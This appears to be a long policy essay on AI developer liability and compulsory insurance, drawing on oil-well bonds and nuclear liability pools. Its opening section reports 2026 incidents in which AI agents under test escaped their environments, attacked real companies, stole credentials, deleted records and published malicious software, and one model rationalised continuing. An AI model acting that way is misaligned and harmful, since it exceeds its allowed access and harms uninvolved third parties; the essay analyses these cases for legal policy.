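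## AI models that entered outside systems in 2026: what liability would have cost

In 2026 several AI developers found that models they were testing had broken into real companies' computer systems. The reported harm was small, but a more dangerous system with the same weakness could do far more. The incidents therefore resemble the near misses for which Weil wants courts to award punitive damages, and they show how little a developer would owe for such an incident under current law.

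### What the companies disclosed

On 21 July OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cites an investigation that found about 700 agents carried out the attack.

The news led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search found three intrusions. In September Anthropic added a fourth, which the first search had missed. Each time, Anthropic had given a model a security exercise against a fictional target and told the model it had no internet access. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error left them connected to the internet.

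| Model | What it did to outsiders |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took login details, downloaded user data and deleted records at a company that shared the fictional target's name |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application, and stopped when it realised that the target was real |

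By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the first three companies, and neither had noticed the incidents. Anthropic said it was helping them repair the damage but did not report paying them. It first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

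Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

### Proving that the developer was careless

A victim suing for negligence would have to prove that the developer took less than reasonable care and that this caused a kind of harm the law compensates. Two years before the intrusions, van der Merwe and colleagues described a similar case, in which researchers ask a model to write a computer worm and the worm escapes the test environment. They thought the developer could plausibly be liable for its poor containment. But their worm damaged property on millions of machines, whereas the victims of the 2026 intrusions mostly lost time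 and money.

Anthropic's own account would help a victim prove carelessness. It lists measures that could have prevented the intrusions or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet before a test and monitoring tests while they ran. Checking a connection costs little, so under the Hand formula a developer could be negligent for skipping it even if the expected harm was small.

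Live monitoring costs more, and a developer might argue that nobody could have expected a model to attack a real company. That argument became much weaker after 21 July, because every other developer could learn from OpenAI's report what could happen. Courts also treat a failure to follow industry practice as strong evidence of negligence, and that practice is changing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that blocks a model's attempts to break out of a test, ends the task and alerts a person. If other developers build similar systems, a developer without one will find it harder to defend itself in court.

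The developer had a full record of what its model did, which would make causation easier to prove than it often is in claims about AI. Dividing the blame would be harder. The partner that built the tests might share it, and so might the victims, since the models got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. Most states reduce damages in proportion to the victim's own carelessness, which gives likely targets some reason to protect themselves. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that senators have also been asking how to strengthen government systems against such attacks.

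A victim would have an easier case if a human employee had done the same thing. An employer normally pays for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it supervised them carefully. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the Senate that the published accounts would read like a confession if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" (quoted in Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). But an AI system is not legally an employee, so its recklessness doesn't automatically count as the company's. The victim has to show that people at the company did something careless. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil 2026) proposes three changes, partly to make AI companies answer for the conduct of their systems.

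### Losses that courts do not count

Even a victim who proved carelessness might recover very little. American courts usually refuse to make a careless party compensate others for financial losses that don't follow from an injury or from damage to their property. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a leak at a storage site had driven thousands of households out of a Los Angeles suburb for months. California's Supreme Court held that local businesses could not recover the income they lost when their customers left. It saw no workable way to decide which of the many people who lose money after such an accident should be able to sue.

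The rule could bar most claims over the AI intrusions. A company that learns of an intrusion has to pay people to investigate it, change passwords and check the data, even though nothing physical was damaged. The company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted has a better claim because it could argue that the records were its property. Courts disagree, however, about whether data counts as property.

People whose details were in a database would also have trouble recovering damages, unless someone misused them. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm cannot by itself support a claim for damages in federal court. Much of the concern about a near miss is about this kind of risk.

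The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on computer misuse, measures loss more generously. Victims can recover what they spent investigating an intrusion and restoring their data, as long as the loss reaches $5,000 within a year. But the Act requires intentional access, and nobody at these companies told a model to attack a real business. It also rules out lawsuits over negligent software design, which would otherwise be the obvious way to sue a developer.

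Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not seek charges under the Act as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, disagreed in part, arguing that after several such incidents a company can no longer say it didn't know what its models could do. That is a good argument in a negligence claim, which requires only that the developer foresaw the risk. It is weaker under the Act, because a developer can know that models sometimes break into systems without knowing that one is doing so now. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to show that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised.

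The Federal Trade Commission could instead treat an intrusion as an unfair business practice. But it generally cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, so the threat would come mainly from the order that followed, which would be expensive to violate.

### What a near miss would cost the developer

Suppose a developer's tests cause three small intrusions a year, and each victim spends $200,000 on cleanup. If half of that spending is recoverable and victims have an even chance of winning, the developer expects to pay a quarter of the $600,000 total, or $150,000 a year.

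Suppose the same poor containment also carries a one-in-a-million chance each year of a disaster that does $10tn of harm. The developer is worth $380bn, so its owners can lose no more than that.

| Source of harm | Expected harm per year | What the owners expect to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Small intrusions | $600,000 | $150,000 |
| Disaster | $10m | $380,000 |
| Total | $10.6m | $530,000 |

Live monitoring that prevented both would be well worth $5m a year to society, but it would save the owners only $530,000. Strict liability with full recovery for the small intrusions would raise that saving to $980,000, but the developer would have no financial reason to install the monitoring unless victims collected nearly eight times their losses. In this example, the measure of damages affects the developer's incentive much more than the standard of fault does.

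A court could consider the disaster that might have happened when it decides whether the developer was careless. The Hand formula compares the cost of a precaution with all the harm it would be expected to prevent, and here the $5m cost is less than the $10.6m expected harm. But once the court has found negligence, it awards compensation only for the harm that happened. A large developer whose very careless conduct led to a near miss might therefore owe an amount it would hardly notice. Punitive damages could make up the difference, but courts usually require outrageous conduct, and a mistake in setting up a test probably doesn't qualify.

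Developers face pressures other than damages. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble, and later extended its search to about 481 million records. It may well have spent more on its response than the victims could have recovered. Customers, regulators and its own staff probably influenced the company more than the threat of a lawsuit did.

### Proposals to change the law

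Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to Eastland. Others want Congress to make suing easier or add criminal penalties. California and the European Union already have relevant laws, although the EU's changes take effect only on 9 December 2026.

| Law or proposal | When the developer pays | What it pays | Status in early December 2026 |
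|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tort law | When its carelessness causes harm | Proven losses, often excluding purely financial ones | In force |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | When it lacked reasonable safeguards, and knew or should have known that its agent could hack | Civil damages and criminal penalties | Introduced in October |
| CLAIM Act | When its agents harm third parties | Damages to those harmed | Discussion draft |
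| SAFE AI Act | When its models take unintended actions against third parties | Damages to those harmed | Discussion draft |
| California's SB 53 | When it breaks duties on safety plans and reporting | Up to $1m per violation, paid to the state | In force |
| EU Product Liability Directive | When a defective product harms a person | Compensation only | Covers software from 9 December |

The case for relying on existing law is that courts can adapt it as the technology changes. Ohm praised this flexibility at a Senate hearing on 30 September, and thought that state tort law could already hold AI companies accountable. But Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may not be strong enough, and that few precedents define how careful a developer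 has to be. Courts will produce those precedents only if victims sue, and a company that has lost $200,000 may decide that suing a much richer developer isn't worth it.

At the same hearing, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. By the next day, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a bill (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley had earlier described it as a measure against reckless design. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarises a version closer to negligence for developers, who would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew or should have known that their agent could hack. An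 operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.

This bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which already counts the cost of investigating an intrusion as a loss. If victims could recover that cost without proving intent, the developer in the example might expect to pay close to $600,000 a year for small intrusions instead of $150,000. But compensation alone would still leave out the $10m of expected harm from a disaster.

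The criminal penalties might have more effect. Murphy has said that executives could face prison, a threat that doesn't depend on how much the company can pay. But these intrusions happened during safety tests, and a manager who could go to prison because a test went wrong may run fewer dangerous tests and release models whose abilities nobody has properly measured. Congress could reduce this risk by making clear that releasing an untested model is at least as serious as testing one badly.

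The full title of Representative Trahan's draft is the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, according to the Targeted News Service notice. It could make victims more likely to collect damages by making it easier for third parties to sue, and would matter most where victims now give up because the law is unclear.

The draft SAFE AI Act covers unintended actions, so a developer could not defend itself by saying that nobody meant the model to attack anyone. A careful developer would also have to pay only if the final wording makes this liability strict. Either draft would help the victims of these intrusions more if it covered purely financial losses.

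The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 US Senate bill, has separate sections on developers' and deployers' liability for harm to a "business or consumer", so companies could be among those it protects. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. If it also displaced ordinary state negligence claims without giving victims another right to sue, it could reduce developers' expected liability.

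### California and Europe

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, follow them and report certain incidents to the state. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says New York and Illinois have passed laws on the same subjects, and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a fast-changing technology. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. The penalties depend on how serious the violation was, up to $1m per violation, and none of the money goes to victims.

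SB 53 probably did not require developers to report most of the 2026 intrusions. The law covers incidents such as a loss of control that injures or kills someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Nobody reported any injuries, and Anthropic found no attempt by its models to evade oversight.

Even where the duty applies, a maximum penalty of $1m is small for a large developer. If a company has a 10% chance of being caught hiding an incident, its expected penalty is at most $100,000. The cap weakens the law less when a single failure breaches several duties, or when the publicity costs the company more than the fine.

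The EU's product liability directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of carelessness, and the revised version expressly treats software as a product. It also makes defects easier to prove by letting courts order a company to hand over evidence, and presume a defect when one is likely but excessively difficult to prove because the technology is complex. These rules raise expected liability by making victims more likely to win, without increasing the award.

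The businesses whose systems the models entered would still get nothing under the directive. Only individuals can claim, and the directive does not cover purely financial loss, property used solely for business or data used for work. A developer might also argue that it had not yet put a model under test on the market. The directive would help more if a released agent deleted a family's photographs or injured a patient.

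### Whether heavier damages would discourage disclosure

At least two of the companies that Anthropic's models attacked learned about it only because Anthropic told them. Heavier damages would give developers more reason to prevent intrusions but would also discourage them from disclosing any that occurred.

Suppose that an intrusion does $1m of harm, and that if the developer says nothing, there is a 10% chance that someone else finds out. To keep the example simple, assume the developer always pays once the intrusion is known.

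| Rule | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| $1m compensation | $1m | $100,000 |
| $20m near-miss award | $20m | $2m |
| $20m award, cut to $1.5m for prompt disclosure | $1.5m | $2m |
| $20m award, raised to $220m for concealment | $20m | $22m |

Under the first two rules, a developer expects to pay less if it stays silent, and raising the award from $1m to $20m greatly widens the gap. Reducing the award for prompt disclosure solves this only if the reduction is very large. The developer then expects to pay only $1.5m for each intrusion, so it loses most of the extra incentive to prevent them. The surcharge also encourages disclosure, but it keeps the cost of an intrusion at $20m.

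The surcharge also follows from the damages multiplier. A developer that reports every intrusion always pays, so its damages need no multiplier. One that hides them pays one time in ten and should owe ten times as much, or $200m here. The extra $20m makes hiding intrusions more expensive, on average, than reporting them.

American courts should find a surcharge for concealment easier to accept than punitive damages for a careless test. In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court told judges to consider deceit, and in *Gore* it said a higher ratio of punitive to compensatory damages may be justified when an injury is hard to detect. However, a surcharge adds no deterrent for a developer that would already lose everything if the incident came to light.

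Congress has reduced damages to encourage companies to confess to price-fixing. Companies that fix prices normally owe their victims three times the loss. Under a 2004 law, a company that wins leniency from prosecutors by confessing, and then helps the victims with their case, owes only the actual loss. The same approach would let a developer that promptly reported an incident pay compensation without punitive damages. But a price-fixer that confesses helps convict the rest of the cartel, so the public gains more from reducing its damages than it would from reducing those of a developer that reports only on itself.

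The federal government has so far relied on threats. On 9 October, President Trump's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and warned that it would not tolerate delay, according to Eastland. The task force did not specify the consequences. Requiring speed can make the first report less accurate. Anthropic published its first account a week after starting its search, and had to change the number of incidents and its explanation of them. If a developer loses its reduction whenever an early report turns out to be incomplete, its lawyers will advise it to wait.

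They may also advise it to write less. Federal courts do not let a plaintiff use safety improvements made after an accident to prove negligence, but many admit a company's own report on what went wrong. Anthropic's list of measures that might have prevented the intrusions would be useful evidence against it. Congress could bar such reports from court, as it already bars the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from lawsuits over crashes. Victims would then need access to the underlying records, since the developer may hold the only evidence of what its model did.

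None of this affects a developer that doesn't look for intrusions. Anthropic found its intrusions by searching old records that nobody had asked it to search. A company that never does so has nothing to report or conceal, so a surcharge that applied only to known incidents would reward it for its ignorance. The surcharge would have to cover incidents that a reasonable search would have found, and developers would have to keep the records needed for such a search.

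## Compulsory cover in Texas oil fields and nuclear power

In other dangerous industries, some firms could not pay damages if they caused harm, so legislatures make them arrange payment in advance. A firm may have to buy liability insurance or post a bond, which is a sum the state can collect if the firm fails to meet its obligations. The firm can put up the cash for the bond itself or pay a company called a surety to guarantee it.

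Insurance often makes people less careful because someone else bears the loss. But a firm with almost nothing to lose already takes little care, and a premium can make it pay for risks it used to ignore. In the running example, where an accident does $1bn of harm, a developer with almost no assets takes no precaution. The table shows what it would spend on precaution and premiums under three compulsory policies, with its cheapest choice in bold.

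| Precaution | $1bn of cover, priced to the developer's risk | $1bn of cover for a flat $20m | $600m of cover, priced to the developer's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40m | **$20m** | $24m |
| Basic | $30m | $30m | **$22m** |
| Extended | **$28m** | $38m | $24m |
| Exhaustive | $38m | $50m | $34.8m |

Under the first policy, the developer's premium reflects the full expected harm, so the developer chooses extended precaution. Under the third, it stops at basic precaution, because extended precaution saves it money only if the premium reflects more than 80 cents of each dollar of harm.

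The flat premium gives the developer no reason to take any precaution. The insurer would collect $20m and expect to pay $40m. Doubling the premium would cover the shortfall but would not encourage precaution, because the developer would still pay the same whatever it did. A flat premium would also do harm if the law applied it to a developer rich enough to pay for the accident, because that developer would have chosen extended precaution without insurance and could now drop it.

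To price the risk, an insurer has to see what the developer does and check that the developer keeps doing it. The insurer also has overheads to cover. If it charged 50% more than the expected harm, the developer would still choose extended precaution, but the developer's total cost would rise from $28m to $33m. The developer would then abandon any release that would earn between $28m and $33m, even though it was worth making.

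### Bonds for Texas drillers

The best evidence that compulsory cover works comes from Texas oil and gas. Many wells there belong to small firms, which can avoid cleanup costs by going bankrupt. Operators are supposed to plug wells that stop producing. If an operator disappears before doing so, it leaves an orphan well, which can leak into groundwater until the state plugs it.

In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every operator to post a bond. An operator could post $2 per foot of well depth, or a single bond for all its wells, set at $25,000 for up to ten wells and $250,000 for 100 or more. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that sureties set their prices based on an operator's finances and safety record.

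Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the bonds' effects by using their gradual introduction in Texas. Each operator had to renew its licence each year in a month the regulator assigned, and had to post a bond at its first renewal after February 2002. In any month of the following year, some operators therefore had bonds and others did not, for reasons unrelated to how they ran their wells.

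Many of the smallest operators left the industry. The table, from the *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, gives the share of operators that left each year, with years running from March to February.

| Operators by size | 2001 | 2002 (bonds introduced) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
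| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The smallest fifth had yearly revenue of less than about $27,000, so even a modest bond was a serious expense. The largest fifth took in more than about $1m a year, and the bonds had no visible effect on how many of them left.

Production fell much less than the number of firms. It fell by about 5% among the smallest 80% of operators when they posted their bonds, and most of that production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Among the smallest 60%, about 13% of the most productive leases changed hands that year, compared with 4% in the years before and after. Some expensive production stopped, but Boomhower thinks the social cost of that production may have exceeded its benefit.

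Operators leaving the industry abandoned about 16 wells a month before the bonds and about three a month afterwards. Measured per lease, the fall was 65%. Violations of the rules on protecting water and plugging idle wells fell by 25% overall and by 33% among the smallest 80% of operators. Large operators' violations barely changed, as expected if they could already pay for the damage they did.

Boomhower estimates the damage from an average orphan well at about $120,000, mostly from the risk to groundwater, but warns that this figure depends on many strong assumptions. If it is right, 13 fewer orphan wells a month avoided about $20m in damage a year.

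A comparison with Louisiana, which did not change its rules at the same time, gives similar results for departures and orphan wells. The evidence on blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) is weaker. Blowouts per active drilling rig fell by 69% in Texas, or by 51% after allowing for the trend in Louisiana. But the records often do not identify the operator, so the fall may have had little to do with small firms.

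Part of the improvement came from the worst small operators leaving rather than from operators taking more care. Their exit is a gain if their wells did more harm than good. In the running example, the $1bn policy would likewise stop a developer without assets from releasing a system that earned $15m but cost society at least $28m. But a surety may also turn away a careful newcomer for lack of a track record.

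The bonds had these effects even though they were small. According to one estimate in the appendix, plugging a Texas well cost $5,600 on average at the time. A bond at $2 a foot would have been $6,000 for a well 3,000 feet deep, but an operator with 100 wells could post only $2,500 per well. The bonds therefore covered more of the plugging cost for the smallest operators, who were the most likely to go bankrupt.

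### Prices that ignore the risk

Two other studies help separate the effect of limited liability from the effect of pricing. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to charge parent companies for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Pat Akey and Ian Appel, in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), found that the affected subsidiaries then released 5% to 9% more toxic chemicals. This seems to be because they spent less on pollution controls, not because they produced more. The accident model predicts such a cut in precaution when owners have less to lose.

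Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied leaks from underground fuel tanks in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011). Michigan had run a public fund that paid to clean up leaks without charging owners of riskier tanks more. When the state closed the fund, owners had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for riskier tanks. Leaks then fell by over 20% compared with neighbouring states. They estimate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks in eight years. Owners had cover under both systems, so leaks probably fell because of how insurers priced it.

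Governments also let compulsory cover lose its value. In 1951 the US government set a minimum bond of $25,000 for all of a company's federal wells in a state, and kept it there for decades while prices rose about tenfold. By 2019 the average federal bond was $2,122 per well, while clean-up cost $71,000, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026). An operator with no other assets would lose only three cents for each dollar of clean-up it avoided. The government later raised its minimum bonds, but a proposed rule would return the statewide minimum to $25,000.

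Texas has a similar problem. *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (Cowan, 2026) reports that the bill for the state's orphan wells has reached a record $202m, because there are more wells, they are deeper, and plugging costs more. The bonds led operators to abandon fewer wells when they left, but did not secure enough money to plug the ones they did abandon.

Large firms can also transfer their wells to firms with fewer assets. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that owners often transfer low-revenue wells, which tend to go to low-revenue firms. The wells produce about as much as before, but the new owners are less likely to plug them. An AI developer might likewise move a risky model to a company with few assets. A law could prevent this by attaching the required cover to the model, so that any new owner had to maintain the same policy.

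### How nuclear operators share the bill

A bad accident at a nuclear plant could do far more harm than any one operator or insurer could pay for. Congress therefore passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires operators to arrange cover and limits what they owe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the figures for July 2025.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount for one accident |
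|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The plant's insurers | First $500m |
| Industry pool | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, in equal shares | Up to $158m per reactor, or about $15bn |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5% more, or about $0.8bn |
| Anything above that | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The industry's liability is therefore capped at about $16.3bn. Operators pay into the pool only after an accident has used up the private insurance, and each reactor's share is limited to $24.7m a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Victims of a very large accident might wait more than six years for the last of the money. If the damage exceeds the cap, the Act commits Congress to consider further relief but does not specify how to fund it.

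In return for the limit, operators give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. Victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless, so the industry is more likely to pay up to the limit. Supporters argue that the money also arrives faster. During the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, insurance adjusters gave evacuated families cash for living expenses before they returned home. Claims and legal costs from the accident eventually came to about $71m, and no accident has required money from the second layer.

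### Whether the limit makes reactors less safe

The effect on precaution depends on who bears each part of the loss. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of an accident that does $100bn of harm to the public and costs its owner another $10bn in clean-up and lost electricity sales. A safety measure costing $500,000 a year would halve that chance.

| Who would otherwise bear the loss | Expected yearly saving |
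|---|---|
| The owner, for clean-up and lost sales | $250,000 |
| The owner, for its share of the pool | $4,000 |
| The plant's insurers | $13,000 |
| The owners of the other 94 reactors | $390,000 |
| Victims or taxpayers | $2.1m |

The measure would prevent about $2.75m of expected loss a year, but the owner would save only $254,000 and so would not pay for it. If there were no limit and the owner had $30bn to lose, it would save $750,000 and adopt the measure.

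The economist Anthony Heyes makes this argument in the policy magazine Regulation (2002). He accepts that an accident would be enormously expensive for an operator even with the limit, but points out that the harm to the public would be far greater. The limit also gives safety regulators more to do, because they have to require the measures that operators have no financial reason to take.

The usual reply is that the pool gives operators a reason to watch one another. In the example, the other owners would save $390,000, so the owners as a group would gain from a measure that one of them would refuse. Neutron Economy (2013), a blog, repeats the argument that the Act therefore rewards companies for sharing technical information they would normally guard. But the pool covers only part of the harm. If the measure cost $1m, the owners as a group would save less than that and would not want it,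 although it would still be well worth having.

American operators monitor one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979. It inspects and rates every plant and shares lessons from small failures. The timing suggests that the pool was not the main reason they founded it. Congress had created the pool in 1975, when each reactor's share was at most $5m, but operators set up INPO only after the accident at Three Mile Island had damaged the whole industry's reputation and brought the threat of stricter regulation. The much larger payments that the pool now requires may help to sustain the monitoring, but nobody has measured how much they help.

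There is also no good evidence that the limit has weakened care. Heyes found almost no hard data on the question. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman studied reactors that regulated utilities had sold to independent companies, which earn money only when their reactors run. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and by some measures it improved. This suggests that the fear of losing revenue can encourage care, at least against the ordinary faults that shut a reactor down. But we can infer little from it about how much more owners would spend on preventing a disaster if the limit were higher.

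Economists have instead tried to value the limit as a subsidy, meaning the insurance premiums it saves operators. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, extrapolated from the premiums for the first layer of insurance to estimate the subsidy at $22m per reactor per year for the period after Congress raised the limit in 1988. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found that a misreading of the insurance contracts had made this estimate four to ten times too high, which would put the subsidy between about $2m and $5.5m. Heyes later called both estimates unreliable at best, because the method assumes that insurers know the chance of a disaster and he thought they were as ignorant of it as everyone else.

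A firm that doesn't have to insure against a risk saves money every year, whether or not the accident happens. Some supporters still deny that there is a subsidy. Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"* quotes Rothwell's later conclusion that there has been no direct one, because the government has never had to pay accident victims. Earth Track, a critic of energy subsidies, says that even the Japanese government's estimate of the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster is more than 15 times the largest American pool. Three reactors failed at Fukushima, and the Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar American accident would have a limit of $47.8bn, so the gap would be smaller but still very large.

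New kinds of reactor can fall outside the pool. A reactor below 100 megawatts needs only the first layer of cover, at no more than $74m, and total liability for one is capped at $560m. The company NuScale designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors, and its owner would pay nothing towards an accident elsewhere. Other operators would have no money at stake in how the plant was run, even though its design would have the shortest safety record. An AI law that exempted models below a certain size could create the same gap.

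### A pool of AI developers

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a similar pool for the companies that build the most advanced AI models. If one company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the others would have to pay the rest. They would pay nothing in advance. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, according to a formula that might include its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

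In the earlier example of a $1tn accident, a delay costing $3bn would save the owners of a developer worth $380bn only about $1.5bn, so they would release on time. With a pool, the other developers would owe the remaining $620bn if the accident happened, and the delay would save them about $2.5bn. These other developers could offer the first $2bn to wait, and everyone would be better off. Friedman expects less direct agreements, in which companies share safety tools, accept common standards and pay for outside audits.

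With so few AI developers, each would also have more at stake than a nuclear operator does. The owner of one reactor pays about 1% of the pool, while a developer might pay a quarter.

One objection is moral hazard, since a company might take more risks if its rivals had to pay for the damage. Friedman's main answer is that the pool should pay only after the responsible company has exhausted its own assets. That company would be no better off than it is now, because victims already bear whatever it cannot pay. But he also considers exceptions for a company whose failure would set back safety research or hand its technology to less careful owners. Any developer could hope to qualify, so exceptions would weaken the incentive to avoid risk.

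A more basic weakness of the formula is that it uses computing power, model size and revenue, which measure a company's size rather than its care. A developer could lower its share by training a smaller model but not by testing a large one more thoroughly. Its share would also affect only what it paid for other companies' disasters. Better testing would still reduce the developer's own risk of bankruptcy, but the formula would give it no further reason to test.

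An AI developer that inspects its rivals' safety also has a reason to demand unnecessary delays, because it may gain customers whenever a competitor postpones a release. A nuclear operator seldom gains much when another company's reactor shuts down for repairs. Friedman suggests exempting safety agreements from competition law, but this would make it harder to stop companies from using them to slow each other down or keep out newcomers.

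The pool might also shrink when victims needed it. Japan eventually shut down all its reactors after Fukushima, including those that had worked normally. If an AI disaster led governments to halt similar systems, or investors to abandon the whole industry, the other developers could lose much of their value before they had to pay. Four companies worth $1tn together could not cover $620bn if their value halved. The scheme also does nothing unless a court first finds someone liable, as Friedman acknowledges.

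### The state as insurer

The government would insure developers directly, rather than back private insurers, in return for the training-run fee that Trout proposes. It would probably have to help the victims of a disaster anyway, so it might as well charge developers for the risk. No government could pay compensation after human extinction, but the fee could still encourage precaution because developers would pay it before any disaster happened.

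Respondents to the expert survey would estimate only how likely each kind of disaster was for a model trained with a given amount of computing power, while a government agency would estimate how much harm each kind would do. Most respondents would be independent experts, so that developers could not outvote them. The agency could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, so that developers would not be tempted to play down the danger. Developers that coordinated their answers would face heavy fines.

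Trout would return some of the money to developers by matching what they gave to safety research. Each project would receive the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers give $1m each, the project gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)², or $16m, of which the government adds $12m. If one developer gives $4m, the project gets only that $4m. The rule therefore favours research that several developers find useful, which each would otherwise leave the others to fund.

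Trout criticises the fees that the US government once charged nuclear plants for its own cover, because they depended only on a plant's maximum power and rewarded no precaution other than limiting it. The fee he recommends has much the same problem, because it would depend on computing power, adjusted for better algorithms. He hopes the survey will show developers which risks they need to reduce, but it would reward the more careful developers only if its questions covered each one separately.

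Rewarding respondents for unexpectedly common answers may encourage honesty, but it cannot correct a mistake that most experts share. A government that sets the price can also come under pressure to keep it low. Federal oil bonds stayed at their 1951 level for decades even though anyone could look up what it cost to plug a well. A fee based on disputed guesses about a disaster that has never happened would be much easier to reduce.

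A third proposal leaves pricing to a private insurer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, also by Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, recommends requiring the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes. Ideally, a single specialised insurer, jointly owned by the developers, would cover them all. Competing insurers sometimes charge too little to win customers, which a monopoly would not need to do. The law would also bar a developer from using an insurer it owned alone, because that insurer would be risking only the developer's own money. A jointly owned insurer would still need protection from its owners, who might all prefer low premiums and easy inspections.

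| Proposal | When developers pay | Who estimates the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Shared residual liability | After another developer's disaster | Whoever writes the formula |
| State insurer | Before each large training run | An agency and a survey of experts |
| Jointly owned insurer | Premiums, before any disaster | The insurer |

### Pricing a risk with few precedents

Texas sureties could learn which operators were dangerous because they had many to compare, and an operator that broke the rules one year used much the same equipment the next. Boomhower's data cover more than 10,000 operators, about 11,000 rule violations and 3,400 orphan wells. Nuclear insurers have fewer plants to compare, but they can observe reactors of similar design for decades.

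Insurers have much less evidence about the risk of accidents at AI developers than at nuclear reactors. If a serious accident had a 1% chance each year at every reactor and every developer, ten years of records from 95 reactors would contain about nine or ten accidents. Ten years of records from five developers would have a 60% chance of containing none, and a record with no accidents would look the same as that of a much safer industry. Most of the systems in the early records would also be obsolete by then, and a developer's good record with last year's model is weak evidence about a new one with new capabilities.

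Losses from AI may also be more closely linked than losses from oil wells. A leaking well in one Texas county does not make wells elsewhere leak, so a surety can use premiums from safe wells to pay for the leaking ones. If several AI developers use the same training method and it has a hidden flaw, their systems could fail at the same time. An insurer would then need far more capital to offer the same cover, and would have to charge higher premiums.

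Insurers could partly make up for the lack of accident data by using test results and near misses, much as INPO uses small failures at one plant to warn the others. The threat of damages discourages developers from sharing this information, but where cover is compulsory, insurers can refuse to sell them a policy until they do.

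## Private insurance for AI developers: who covers them and whether it makes them safer

AI developers can mostly choose whether to insure against the harm their systems cause, whereas Texas drillers and nuclear operators must arrange coverage. But developers can buy only what insurers will sell, and in 2026 many insurers prepared to stop covering AI.

### How insurers began to exclude AI

Many American businesses hold a general liability policy, which pays when the business injures someone or damages their property. Few older policies mention AI, so insurers usually have to pay for losses that involve it, even though they never charged for the risk. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that this "silent AI" worries insurers because one fault could lead to thousands of similar claims at once. For example, a badly adjusted AI inspection system could pass thousands of faulty products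 before anyone noticed.

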